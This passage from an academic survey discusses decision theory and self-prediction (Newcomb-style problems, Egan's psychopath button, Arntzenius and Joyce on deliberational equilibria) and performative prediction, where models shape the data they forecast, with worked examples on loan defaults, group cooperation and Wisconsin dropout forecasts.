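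Rabinowicz accepts that offering a bet on an act can change how likely the agent is to do it, but he concludes only that bets are a bad way to measure such probabilities, not that the probabilities don't exist. Joyce makes much the same complaint about Levi. Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would avoid the problem. The agent agrees to trade a ticket on act A at a fixed price without knowing whether it will have to buy or sell, so the agreement gives it no motive for or against A. If the agent is 80% sure it will do A, and the ticket pays $100 if it does, the only price at which it expects no loss on either side is $80. The bet is hardly practical, because the agent must have no idea which side it will get, but it does connect choice probabilities to betting.

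Without the betting argument, Levi's point about closed options does not support the strong thesis. Being certain that one won't do b may close b as an option, but assigning a 20% probability to doing b leaves it open.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the arguments from agency, vacuity, betting and decision theory. He adds that if the strong thesis is true, an agent has gaps in its probabilities whenever it deliberates rationally. Such gaps would cause serious trouble for the usual definition of conditional probability and for the standard rule for learning from evidence. They would cause less trouble for Spohn, who already takes probabilities conditional on acts as basic.

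Philosophers also disagree about self-prediction outside formal decision theory. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) notes that philosophers usually discuss people like Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he won't write a review he has good reason to write. She instead considers people who predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) rejects a complete ban on using such predictions, but argues that what an ideally rational and strong-willed person would do still matters to people who fall short of that ideal.

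### Beliefs that supply their own evidence

Joyce explains the odd features of choice probabilities with an idea from Elizabeth Anscombe and David Velleman. Someone who says "I'm going for a walk" usually says so because she has decided to go, not because she has studied her own habits. Her belief that she will go helps to make it true. Unlike a belief about the weather, she can form it without first having evidence, because it will be accurate once she holds it. Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*.

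In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) holds that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own acts. In doing so, they create evidence that can outweigh any earlier correlation between their acts and the state of the world. He concludes that, while deliberating, an agent may ignore its evidence about what it is likely to do.

In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) think this brings Joyce close to Levi. They trace Levi's view to Frank Ramsey, who defined a person's probabilities by the bets she would choose. This definition gives her no probability for the choice itself. On their reading, Joyce calls some states beliefs that Ramsey would call intentions. Both sides can agree that a person answers "what will I do?" by deciding what to do, much as she answers "do I believe it's raining?" by thinking about the rain.

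The friendly predictor shows that the dispute is only partly about words. Whatever we call the agent's 80% leaning towards A, we still have to say whether it should count as evidence that A is full. If the agent may ignore this leaning, it isn't stuck with A, because it can come to believe that it will take B, and B then looks worth $200. But it is just as free to believe that it will take A. Epistemic freedom lets the agent leave A's basin but gives it no reason to do so. FixDT's rule of choosing the best self-consistent belief would supply that reason.

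### The friendly predictor without choice probabilities

Without a choice probability, it is unclear what probability the agent should give to the predictor having foreseen A. Call that event F. Spohn showed that if F is more likely given one act than given the other, a probability for F fixes a probability for A:

P(A) = (P(F) − P(F | B)) / (P(F | A) − P(F | B))

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about either box, so the two conditional probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If the agent gives F a probability of 0.74, it must give A a probability of (0.74 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.8. An agent with no probability for A therefore can't have one for F, and can't calculate the causal expected utility of either box.

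The agent can avoid this loop by treating F as independent of its act. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, regards this as characteristic of causal decision theory, since the act can't influence F. The agent then has a fixed probability r for F, which doesn't change as it leans towards A, so A is worth $100r and B is worth $200(1 − r). But the agent needs some basis for r, perhaps how often the predictor foresaw A for earlier players. If that was 80% of the time, the agent values A at $80 and B at $40, so it takes A and probably gets $100. It still prefers A only if r is above 2/3, and it has ignored the fact that the predictor probably foresaw whatever it does.

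The alternative is to use only probabilities conditional on the acts. Levi accepts theories of this kind, and Spohn preferred one by Peter Fishburn. On these theories, A is worth $90 and B is worth $180, as in evidential decision theory, so the agent takes B. Because the theories take conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios, these probabilities exist even for an act the agent is sure it won't do.

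This works only if the agent doesn't know too much about the predictor. Rabinowicz points out that if the agent knows both how likely each prediction is given each act and how likely each act is given each prediction, these probabilities together fix the probability of its choice. Suppose 90% of people who take either box had been predicted to take it, and 90% of people predicted to take either box do take it. Then P(A) = 0.1 + 0.8 × P(F) and P(F) = 0.1 + 0.8 × P(A), so both are 1/2, whatever the agent is inclined to do. Levi argues that Newcomb's problem relies on information of this kind and so isn't a proper decision problem. The same would be true of the friendly predictor problem, but the agent in it still has to take a box.

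Gaifman requires independence only for events on which the agent thinks its choice has no bearing. He thinks an agent in Newcomb's problem that has seen enough people get rich by taking one box can't honestly say that its choice has no bearing on what is inside, even though the contents are already fixed. He therefore takes one box. The same reasoning favours B with the friendly predictor.

### Spohn's change of mind

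Spohn was a firm two-boxer for decades, but in 2012 he argued that causal decision theorists should take one box. His argument starts from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of illness, and a brain scanner checks for the intention. Drinking seems pointless by noon because the scan is over, so it is hard to see how anyone could intend to do it.

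Spohn says the usual model leaves out the agent's decision. A firm decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, so deciding to drink is worthwhile, and the agent drinks at noon without reconsidering. In the same way, the decision to take one box can cause both the act and the prediction. Spohn calls models that include the agent's own decisions *reflexive*. If we remove the decision from such a model, the act and the earlier prediction remain linked by their common cause, though neither causes the other.

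In the earlier case, where a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, Spohn agrees that someone with the desire may as well smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer, a rational person should neither have the desire nor smoke.

He keeps a narrower form of his earlier thesis. In a reflexive model, the agent knows what decision it is making and can have beliefs about what it will do. But to find the best act, it uses the reduced model, which leaves out the decision and every choice probability that follows from it. The agent's belief about what it will do comes from its intention and plays no part in forming that intention.

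If the friendly predictor responded to the agent's decision, the reduced model contains only the probabilities of each prediction given each act, and the agent takes B. If the predictor responded to something earlier, such as the agent's temperament, the model no longer links act and prediction, and the agent again needs a value of r from another source.

The agent's decision can cause the prediction only if the agent decided before the prediction was made, perhaps before it had heard of the boxes. Spohn admits that this may be the weak point in his account of Newcomb's problem. He suggests that a rational agent may discover while deliberating that it was committed all along, just as people have a settled view on whether polar bears live in Africa without ever having considered it. An agent that is 80% sure it will take A would then have to conclude either that it has misread its commitments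 or that it was not fully rational when the predictor examined it.

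## Performative prediction: models that change the data they predict

A model's forecasts can come true for much the same reason as an agent's belief about its own choice, even though the model doesn't deliberate. Suppose a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant has a high risk of default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely, and the bank trains its next model on the result. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, and call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. Retraining plays the role that deliberation has in Skyrms's theory. Each round replaces one set of forecasts with another, but the bank learns the effects of its forecasts by using them, whereas Skyrms's agent works out the effects of its beliefs before acting.

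### Stable models and optimal models

A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map* D takes each θ to D(θ), the distribution of the data that appear once the model is in use. D(θ) does not depend on which models were deployed earlier, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution. L(θ, φ) is the average loss of model φ on data from D(θ).

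*Repeated risk minimisation* is the formal name for retraining. In each round, the owner deploys the current model, collects data and switches to the model that fits those data best:

next θ = the φ that minimises L(θ, φ)

A model is *performatively stable* if this rule returns it unchanged, which makes it a fixed point of retraining. A model is *performatively optimal* if it minimises L(θ, θ), a model's loss on the data that its own deployment would produce. An owner can check a deployed model's stability by looking for another model that fits the existing data better. Checking optimality is harder, because those data usually don't show how an untried model would perform once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe.

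Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, relate both ideas to games. A stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium because it is the best reply to the data as they are. An optimal model corresponds to a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits first, knowing how the other will respond. With the friendly predictor, an agent that could commit before the prediction would choose B, so only B is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

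An optimal model need not be stable, or even accurate. In an example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, a forecaster sees a coin marked plus or minus and puts the chance of heads at 1/2 + θ for a plus and 1/2 − θ for a minus. The forecast affects the toss, so the true chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ for a plus and 0.3 − 0.2θ for a minus. At θ = 0.25 the forecast for a plus is 75%, the coin lands heads 75% of the time, and the model is stable. But the squared loss is lowest at θ = 1/3, where the forecast is 83% and the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. The coin has become more predictable, which lowers the loss by more than the forecast's error raises it.

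Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which fits the current data, from *steering*, which moves the data to where they are easier to predict. Replacing the stable coin model with the optimal one raises the loss on the existing data by about 0.007, and the shift in the data then lowers the loss by about 0.011. FixDT would not allow this tradeoff because it is restricted to accurate beliefs.

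### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity is how far the data can move per unit of change in the parameters. The measure of distance is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- Smoothness is how much the slope of the loss can change per unit of movement in the data.
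- Strong convexity is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, at the least.

They combine into one number:

ρ = (sensitivity × smoothness) / strong convexity

If two deployed models are a distance d apart, their retrained replacements are at most ρd apart. When ρ is below 1, there is therefore exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model. At ρ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable model to less than a thousandth of its initial value.

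The proof compares one round starting from two deployed models that differ by 1. Their data differ by at most the sensitivity, so the slopes of their average losses at any given point differ by at most sensitivity × smoothness. The more sharply a loss curves, the smaller the move that cancels a given difference in slope, so the two minima are at most (sensitivity × smoothness) / strong convexity apart.

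The theorem also shows when there can be several equilibria to choose between. Retraining doesn't change a stable model, so it can't change the distance between two of them. But if ρ is less than 1, retraining brings any two different models closer together. Several stable models can therefore exist only if ρ is at least 1.

Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is not met. If the loss is linear in a parameter between −1 and 1, retraining can jump between those two values forever, however weakly the model affects the data. If a small change in the model can make the data change abruptly, there may be no stable model. An example is predicting whether the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 1/2" is true. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0.

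### A default rate that depends on its forecast

Suppose a bank forecasts that a share t of its borrowers will default and sets its interest rates based on that forecast. The share that then defaults is R(t) = 3t² − 2t³, where R is the response map. A low forecast keeps rates low and defaults rare, while a high forecast raises rates so much that most borrowers default. With squared loss, the best single forecast for a group of borrowers is the share of them who defaulted, so retraining replaces t with R(t).

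The equation R(t) = t has the solutions 0, 1/2 and 1. The slope of R is 6t(1 − t), which is 0 at t = 0 and t = 1 and 1.5 at t = 1/2, so 0 and 1 are attracting and 1/2 is repelling. For squared loss, the smoothness and strong convexity constants cancel, so ρ is the steepest slope, 1.5. The table shows the forecasts of two banks that start on either side of 1/2.

| Round | Starting at 0.45 | Starting at 0.55 |
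|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.389 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.336 | 0.664 |
| 4 | 0.263 | 0.737 |
| 5 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| 6 | 0.077 | 0.923 |
| 7 | 0.017 | 0.983 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The banks make errors of the same size in every round, and both eventually forecast perfectly, but almost no borrowers default at one bank and almost all default at the other. Both end points have zero squared loss, so both are performatively optimal as well as stable, and a bank that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either. Squared loss is a proper scoring rule, so neither outcome results from a reward for dishonest forecasts. The agent facing the friendly predictor at least prefers $200 to $100, whereas the bank's loss function doesn't favor either outcome unless someone adds a term that does.

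### Stable models far from the optimum

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together if the data respond weakly and the loss doesn't change too fast as the data change. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed that this can guarantee very little. In a simple version of their example, deploying model θ produces the data point z = 0.75θ, and a model φ has the loss φ²/2 − φz. The best fit is φ = z, so retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each time. Since ρ is 0.75, retraining reliably converges, and the stable model is θ = 0. But a deployed model's loss on its own data is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −θ²/4, which is highest at 0, so the stable model is the worst possible one. If θ can range from −10 to 10, the best models are at the two ends and have a loss 25 lower. The earlier theorem puts the best models within 15 of the stable one, which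 rules out no models because the whole range is within 10 of it.

The loss in this example is half the squared error minus z²/2. The subtracted term depends only on the data, so it doesn't affect comparisons between models on a fixed dataset, but it does change when the deployed model changes the data. With plain squared error, 0 would have been a perfect forecast and the best model, so the example doesn't show that stable models forecast badly. Retraining goes wrong here because it doesn't account for anything the owner values about the data themselves.

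To reach the optimum instead, an owner must learn how the data respond. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) classifies problems by how much is known about the distribution map. If the owner knows nothing about it, *derivative-free* methods deploy slightly different models, measure the loss of each and move in the direction that lowers it. These methods are slow and are guaranteed to find the optimum only if the performative risk L(θ, θ) is convex, which rules out local minima worse than the optimum. Miller and colleagues proved that it is convex when ρ is at most 1/2, provided that mixing two models' parameters never produces data with a higher average loss than mixing the data the two models produce. For ρ between 1/2 and 1, retraining still converges, but the performative risk may no longer be convex.

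Miller and colleagues also propose a faster, two-stage method. The owner first deploys a range of models to estimate the distribution map, then calculates which model would do best if the estimate were correct. This works well when the model shifts the data by an amount proportional to its parameters. For problems where the loss has several local minima, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that explores more widely. Each deployment reveals a distribution of data, not only a loss, so the owner can work out how other models would have scored on those data. If similar models produce similar data, the owner can use these scores to limit how good the untried models could be and rule some of them out without deploying them.

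None of these methods would help the bank that starts at 0.55. Its expected loss falls steadily as its forecast rises from 1/2 to 1, so a search that reduces the loss in small steps also ends with everyone in default. A wider search would find that forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same expected loss.

### How hard it is to find a stable model

When ρ is above 1, retraining may fail to find a stable model. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding an approximately stable model is then *PPAD-complete*, which makes it unlikely that any method can do so quickly in every case. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, often because of a fixed-point theorem, but for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is another of the hardest problems in the class, so a fast method for either problem would give a fast method for both.

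The problem becomes hard almost as soon as ρ passes 1. Let e be the most by which any other model may fit the deployed model's data better. The hard cases have ρ no higher than about 1 + e/0.0147, which is about 1.07 when e is 0.001. The same paper gives a method for cases where ρ exceeds 1 by no more than a small multiple of e⁴. Its running time grows only moderately with the number of parameters and the precision required.

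Such weak feedback is enough because any continuous map T whose fixed points are hard to find can be turned into a forecasting problem in which retraining moves the model from x only a small fraction of the way towards T(x). The two problems have the same fixed points, because the model stops moving only where T(x) = x. A smaller fraction brings ρ closer to 1, but it also makes the steps smaller, so a model that barely moves may still be far from solving the original problem. The hard cases near 1 therefore require more precision.

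Anagnostides and colleagues show that the problem stays hard even with squared loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. The hard cases need many parameters and limits on their values, such as requiring each to lie between 0 and 1. Without limits, a stable model would be the solution to a set of linear equations, so it would be easy to find. With a single parameter, as in the default-rate example, repeatedly halving an interval quickly finds a stable point.

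The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a typical lender or video platform will have trouble. But it weakens the assumption that a system under strong feedback must reach an equilibrium just because one exists.

Optimal models are no easier to find. In *strategic classification*, people change their features to get a better result, as when loan applicants open or close accounts to improve a credit score. Earlier work had shown that finding the best classifier in this setting is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues add that even finding a classifier that no small change would improve is among the hardest local search problems.

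### Penalties and mixtures

*Regularisation*, a common way to steady a model, adds a penalty for large parameters or predictions. The penalty increases the curvature of the loss, which lowers ρ. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to bring ρ below 1 may also remove the equilibria that mattered.

In the default-rate example, suppose the bank adds a penalty of 0.2 × t² to its squared loss. Retraining then gives R(t)/1.2, and the only remaining fixed point is 0, so every bank ends up with no defaults. But the penalty favours low forecasts regardless of whether the outcome is good. If the bank instead forecast the share of borrowers who repay, the response map would have the same formula, and the same penalty would leave only the equilibrium in which nobody repays.

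Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about penalties. In his main example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the videos with high predictions. Let q be a video's quality and f its predicted watch time, both measured relative to the average, and suppose the actual watch time is q + 3f. Plain retraining multiplies any error by 3 each round and diverges. With a penalty of 6 × f², each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 3/7, and retraining converges to f = q/4. The platform then ranks the videos by their true quality, although its feedback is three times as strong as the signal. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty always has this effect when the response is linear and the feedback is positive.

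The penalised forecasts are not accurate, however. When the platform predicts q/4, the actual watch time is 1.75q, seven times as much. The only accurate forecast, f = −q/2, ranks the best videos last, so in this case the penalty helps by preventing a self-consistent forecast. Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote, where real text takes the place of quality, and works out when the starting model's effect dies away. But a linear response has at most one stable point unless the feedback exactly cancels the signal's influence, so the theorem can't show which of several stable points a penalty would select.

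Another approach is to let the owner pick a model at random each time. The result is a *performatively stable mixture* if no single model would have done better on average over all the data that result. In the earlier example, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. An owner who forecasts 0.5 half the time and 0.49 half the time has an average squared loss of 0.255. The best single forecast for the same mixed data has a loss of 0.25, so the mixture is stable to within 0.005, although no single model is stable.

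Farina and Perdomo proved that such mixtures always exist, however abruptly the data respond to the model. This matters because people often act on a threshold. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is above a fixed level, a tiny change in the prediction can greatly change the outcome, and the contraction theorem no longer applies. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), an owner can build the mixture from the successive models of any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose average loss ends up hardly worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. This takes many deployments, though, and a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen new models a year.

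In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of deployments to roughly d × log(1/e), where d is the number of parameters and e is the error allowed. Each deployment rules out part of the space of possible models, much as each guess in a number-guessing game can halve the remaining range. They prove that, when high precision is required, no procedure can do much better in the worst case. If ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of all the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

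Allowing mixtures ensures that a stable prediction exists, but it doesn't settle which one to choose when there are several. In the default-rate example, a bank that forecasts no defaults on some days and universal default on others is always right, so every mixture of the two is stable. Replacing a mixture with its average forecast can fail here because ρ is 1.5. If the bank forecasts universal default three days in four, its average forecast is 75%, but a constant forecast of 75% would lead to a default rate of 84%.

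### Several models at once

Forecasters often share a market, and feedback that would be stable with only one of them can become unstable with several. Suppose several funds forecast a price, and trading on higher forecasts lowers it, so that the price equals a constant minus 0.3 times the sum of the forecasts. If all the funds start with the same forecast and retrain at the same time, each round multiplies their distance from equilibrium by −0.3 times the number of funds. With three funds, the factor is −0.9, so the forecasts alternate between too high and too low but slowly approach equilibrium. With four, the factor is −1.2, so they still alternate but move further from equilibrium each round.

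Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) give a general condition in *The Reflexivity Threshold*. They record in a matrix how far each forecaster's best model can move when any forecaster's model changes by one unit. The matrix's *spectral radius* measures how much a disturbance can grow per round in the long run as it spreads through the network. If it is below 1, there is one stable set of models, and retraining converges to it. For the funds, every entry is 0.3, so the spectral radius is 0.9 with three funds and 1.2 with four.

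Earlier conditions combined all the feedback into a single number and could miss stable cases. If four forecasters form a ring and each affects only the next, with strength 0.6, one earlier condition gives 1.2, which is too high to guarantee that retraining converges. Retraining does converge, because the spectral radius of the matrix of feedback strengths is 0.6.

For spectral radii above 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases in which losses keep mounting for any learner that sees only its own part of the system. The proof covers a limited number of rounds, about 100 when the spectral radius is 1.01. These are worst cases. In the default-rate example, the spectral radius is 1.5, but retraining still converges from every starting point.

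*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies forecasters who adjust their models gradually instead of refitting them completely. As with the funds, each forecast pushes the outcome the other way, and under mild conditions there is only one equilibrium. The forecasters reach it if they adjust slowly enough for the influence they have. But at any fixed speed, enough total influence makes the process chaotic. Some pairs of starting points then lead to paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again. Since every new forecaster adds influence, a market can become chaotic just because more forecasters join, although a single forecaster with enough influence can also cause chaos.

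The agent with a low index of caution in Death in Damascus kept jumping over its only equilibrium in much the same way. Each system has only one equilibrium, but it would still be wrong to predict that the system will be found there.

### Predictions that select an outcome for a group

A forecast about a group can determine which equilibrium the group reaches. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, study a game modelled on problems such as preventing a climate disaster. Each person has some money and can pay part of it to cooperate. If enough people cooperate, everyone keeps the money they have left. Otherwise, everyone risks losing it.

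Suppose ten people have 1 unit each and cooperating costs 0.2 units. If fewer than five cooperate, there is a 40% chance of a disaster in which everyone loses everything. A public forecast names who will cooperate, and everyone trusts it. A person then cooperates only if exactly four others are on the list, because only then would their cooperation bring the total to five. If the list has five names, those five cooperate, the others don't, and the forecast comes true. A blank list also comes true, because nobody can prevent the disaster alone. Both forecasts are accurate, but the group expects to keep 9 units in total after the five-name forecast and 6 after the blank one.

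Suppose the forecaster now retrains for accuracy by predicting that everyone will repeat their last action. If the first list has four names, those four see only three others and defect, while the remaining six each see four and cooperate. The next list therefore has six names. Everyone now thinks the group can manage without them, and nobody cooperates from then on. A first list of any length other than four or five leads to zero cooperation at once. If every length from zero to ten is equally likely, cooperation has only a one in eleven chance of surviving. Góis and colleagues prove that, under fairly general assumptions about the first forecast, the probability of ending with no cooperation approaches one as the group grows.

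In this group, a forecaster could be accurate and still bring about the better outcome by choosing the right list. On some networks, no accurate forecast can do this. Suppose three people stand in a line. Each person's group is that person and their neighbours, and two-thirds of a group must cooperate for it to succeed. The people at the ends need the middle person's help, but the middle person's own group succeeds without it if both ends cooperate. The only forecast that comes true is that nobody will cooperate. To get all three to cooperate, the forecaster would have to mislead the person in the middle.

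A forecaster that misleads people in this model loses some of their trust, because they compare its record with their own expectations. For the three people in a line, Góis and colleagues found that the best policy for the group's welfare can make trust rise and fall in cycles, as the forecaster loses credibility by misleading people and then rebuilds it. They also trained neural networks to issue forecasts to simulated groups of 20. Training for accuracy led to very little cooperation unless the required share of cooperators was low, while training for welfare raised cooperation and lowered accuracy.

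These results assume that people take a forecast literally and cooperate only when their own contribution is decisive. Real groups may be less fragile. But even without those assumptions, when several forecasts would each come true if published, a forecaster who publishes one of them helps decide what happens, whether or not accuracy was the only aim.

### Forecasts in Wisconsin's schools

Evidence from real prediction systems is harder to get, because it requires knowing what would have happened under a different forecast. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, estimated this for the state's Dropout Early Warning System. The system gave each middle-school student an estimated probability of graduating from high school on time and a label of low, moderate or high risk. Schools were advised to help the high-risk students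 first. A high-risk label should therefore make graduation more likely, which would make it a self-negating prophecy.

The researchers had outcomes for about 215,000 students. About 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, against 83% of those labelled moderate and fewer than 70% of those labelled high. The labels sorted students well, but these figures don't measure whether the labels affected graduation. To estimate that effect, the researchers used a *regression discontinuity design*. The system assigned labels by applying cutoffs to a continuous score, so students just on either side of a cutoff were nearly alike except for their label. Any jump in graduation rates at a cutoff is therefore an estimate of the label's effect.

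| Change of label | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval | Students near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

Both estimates point in the intended direction but are compatible with no effect. The analysis covered only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year, so the result isn't explained by districts never opening it, but schools may still have done little with the labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no definite instructions on how to act on a score and kept no systematic record of what they did.

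The state retrained its models every year, but predictions were slow to affect the training data. The 2020–21 model for eighth-graders used students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, and the first two of those five cohorts had left the grade before scores were available. The effect was probably small too. About 11% of students received a high-risk label, so even if their graduation rate rose by 4.8 percentage points, the state's overall rate would rise by only about half a point.

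If a higher forecast of dropping out leads to less dropping out, the response map slopes downwards and can cross the diagonal only once. The system can therefore have only one self-consistent forecast, unlike the bank. The Wisconsin study tests whether forecasts change outcomes, but it gives no evidence about which of several self-consistent forecasts a real system would reach.

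## Does a resting point of deliberation settle what is rational?

When retraining stops changing a model, the model fits the data it produces, but a different model might still have been better. An agent whose choice probabilities have stopped changing is in a similar position. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent must choose from such a resting point. Others think it may choose earlier, or that reaching a resting point does nothing to make a choice rational.

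### The psychopath button

Much of the recent argument began with the philosopher Andy Egan's 2007 counterexamples to causal decision theory. In one, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but not enough to die for it, and he thinks hardly anyone but a psychopath would press the button.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, puts numbers on the case. Pressing is worth 10 if the man is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He starts out 1% sure that he is a psychopath. Learning that he was going to press would raise this to 90%, and learning that he wasn't would lower it to zero. On his starting beliefs:

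U(press) = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9

So causal expected utility favours pressing. But once he has decided to press, he has new evidence about himself:

U(press) = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89

Now he would rather not press. If he changes his mind, he becomes sure he is no psychopath, and pressing looks worth 10.

Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational and refraining is rational, because nobody should choose what they confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. Armendt answers that Egan takes the result of the causal calculation at one moment and judges it by the beliefs of a later one. At 1% the calculation favours pressing, at 90% it favours refraining, and each result is right for the beliefs that went into it. Armendt also doubts the intuition that only refraining is rational, because it comes from deliberating for one step and then stopping, when one more step would make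 pressing look good again.

Arif Ahmed, a critic of causal decision theory, argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if the theory is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases too, so the button adds little to the objections to it. But a causal reasoner who decides to take both of Newcomb's boxes is still content with that decision after updating on it, while the man at the button is unhappy with whichever decision he makes.

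### Arntzenius: a rational agent does not foresee regret

Arntzenius thinks that difference is the real problem. He holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision, a principle he names after Edith Piaf, who sang "Non, je ne regrette rien". If a friend who shares all your values and starting beliefs learns something more, and can advise you what to do but can't tell you what she learned, you should take the advice. Your future self is like that friend if she differs from you only in having more information, so you shouldn't do now what you know she would advise against.

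To avoid regret, the man at the button has to change his mind gradually, as in Skyrms's adjustment rules. Let x be his probability of pressing, so that his probability of being a psychopath is 0.9x. Then:

U(press) = 10 − 110 × 0.9x = 10 − 99x

This equals the value of refraining when x = 10/99, or about 10%, and his probability of being a psychopath is then 1/11. (Arntzenius prints slightly different figures, and −80 where the numbers above give −89, but the argument doesn't depend on them.)

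Game theorists would call this a *mixed decision*, a decision to do certain acts with certain probabilities. Arntzenius finds that hard to take literally, because people seldom have a device that will choose for them with set chances, and anyone who did would face a different problem with more options. He tentatively suggests that making a mixed decision just means having certain probabilities for one's acts when deliberation ends. He admits it is "odd, to say the least" that decision theory would then evaluate what an agent believes it will do instead of the acts themselves.

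Arntzenius also treats the step-by-step process as a teaching aid. An ideally rational person would never have had the wrong probabilities, and so is always at an equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, he requires that the person be at one with the highest utility. With the friendly predictor, the agent must therefore be certain of B, as FixDT also requires, by a very similar rule.

But the ban on foreseeable regret does not supply that extra requirement. An agent certain of A expects to find $100 there and nothing in B, so it has nothing to regret. The only reason Arntzenius gives is that it would be "a bit unfortunate" for an ideally rational person to end up in the worse equilibrium. The two certainties differ in value because of what the predictor did, and causal theorists refuse to make that kind of comparison in Newcomb's problem. Arntzenius makes it only among equilibria, so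 he still takes both of Newcomb's boxes.

### Joyce: use the free evidence, then pick

James Joyce defended a different use of equilibrium in articles from 2012 and 2018. As Armendt explains it, Joyce requires an agent to use all the free information that bears on its decision, including its own inclinations, so the man at the button should keep recalculating until his inclinations stop changing. At that point, every act he still gives some probability has the same causal expected utility, and he may choose among those acts however he likes.

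For Joyce, then, it is permissible for the man to press. If he presses, he will come to think he is probably a psychopath and will wish he hadn't. If he refrains, he will think that pressing would have been worth 10 and will wish he had pressed. Joyce accepts this foreseen regret because neither act avoids it. Arntzenius thinks regret rules out settling on either act, so he holds that the rational state is to be about 10% inclined to press. Joyce instead judges the acts from that state.

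They also disagree about the friendly predictor. An agent that starts 80% sure it will choose A, and uses everything its deliberation reveals, becomes certain it will choose A. It then has nothing left to learn, so the duty to use free evidence gives it no reason to prefer B.

Armendt thinks both views add something that causal decision theory doesn't need. On his "unadorned" version, the rational act is the one with the highest causal expected utility given the agent's beliefs when deliberation ends, even if deliberation hasn't reached equilibrium. Deliberation takes time, and the exact equilibrium can be hard to work out when the payoffs are uneven. Someone who recognises a problem like the button can just pick, because the acts would be tied at equilibrium.

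That advice suits the button case because every starting belief leads to the same equilibrium, at least if the agent adjusts slowly. With the friendly predictor, the belief the agent ends up with depends on the one it started with.

### The poorer of two self-confirming options

In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) object that causal decision theory allows an agent to take the poorer of two options when each looks better to an agent who expects to choose it. Taking A for $100 seems a clear mistake when people who take B get $200. Lauro and Huttegger reply that small changes in how an agent deliberates can overturn the verdict, but that doesn't help in this case, because both basins of attraction survive such changes.

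Spencer and Wells offer a better defence, although they wrote it for Newcomb's problem. They argue that people who take one box get rich because they choose in rooms that contain more than $1,000,000, while people who take both choose in rooms that contain $1,000. The difference in wealth is due to luck with the room and is not evidence of who chose well. Similarly, an agent that takes B chooses in a room with $200, but an agent that takes A chooses in a room with $100 and can say that it got all the money available.

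This answers the complaint that A-takers are poorer, but it doesn't explain why an agent should rely on its own expectation to decide which kind of room it is probably in.

### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells also describe a case in which luck with the room can't be the explanation. The agent can take an envelope containing $40, box A, or box B, but only one of the three. The boxes hold $100 in total, placed there by a reliable predictor called the Frustrater. If it predicted that the agent would take box A, it put the $100 in box B, and if it predicted box B, it put the $100 in box A. If it predicted the envelope, it put $50 in each box.

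Let a, b and e be the agent's probabilities of taking box A, box B and the envelope, and treat the predictor as infallible. Then:

U(box A) = 100b + 50e

U(box B) = 100a + 50e

U(envelope) = 40

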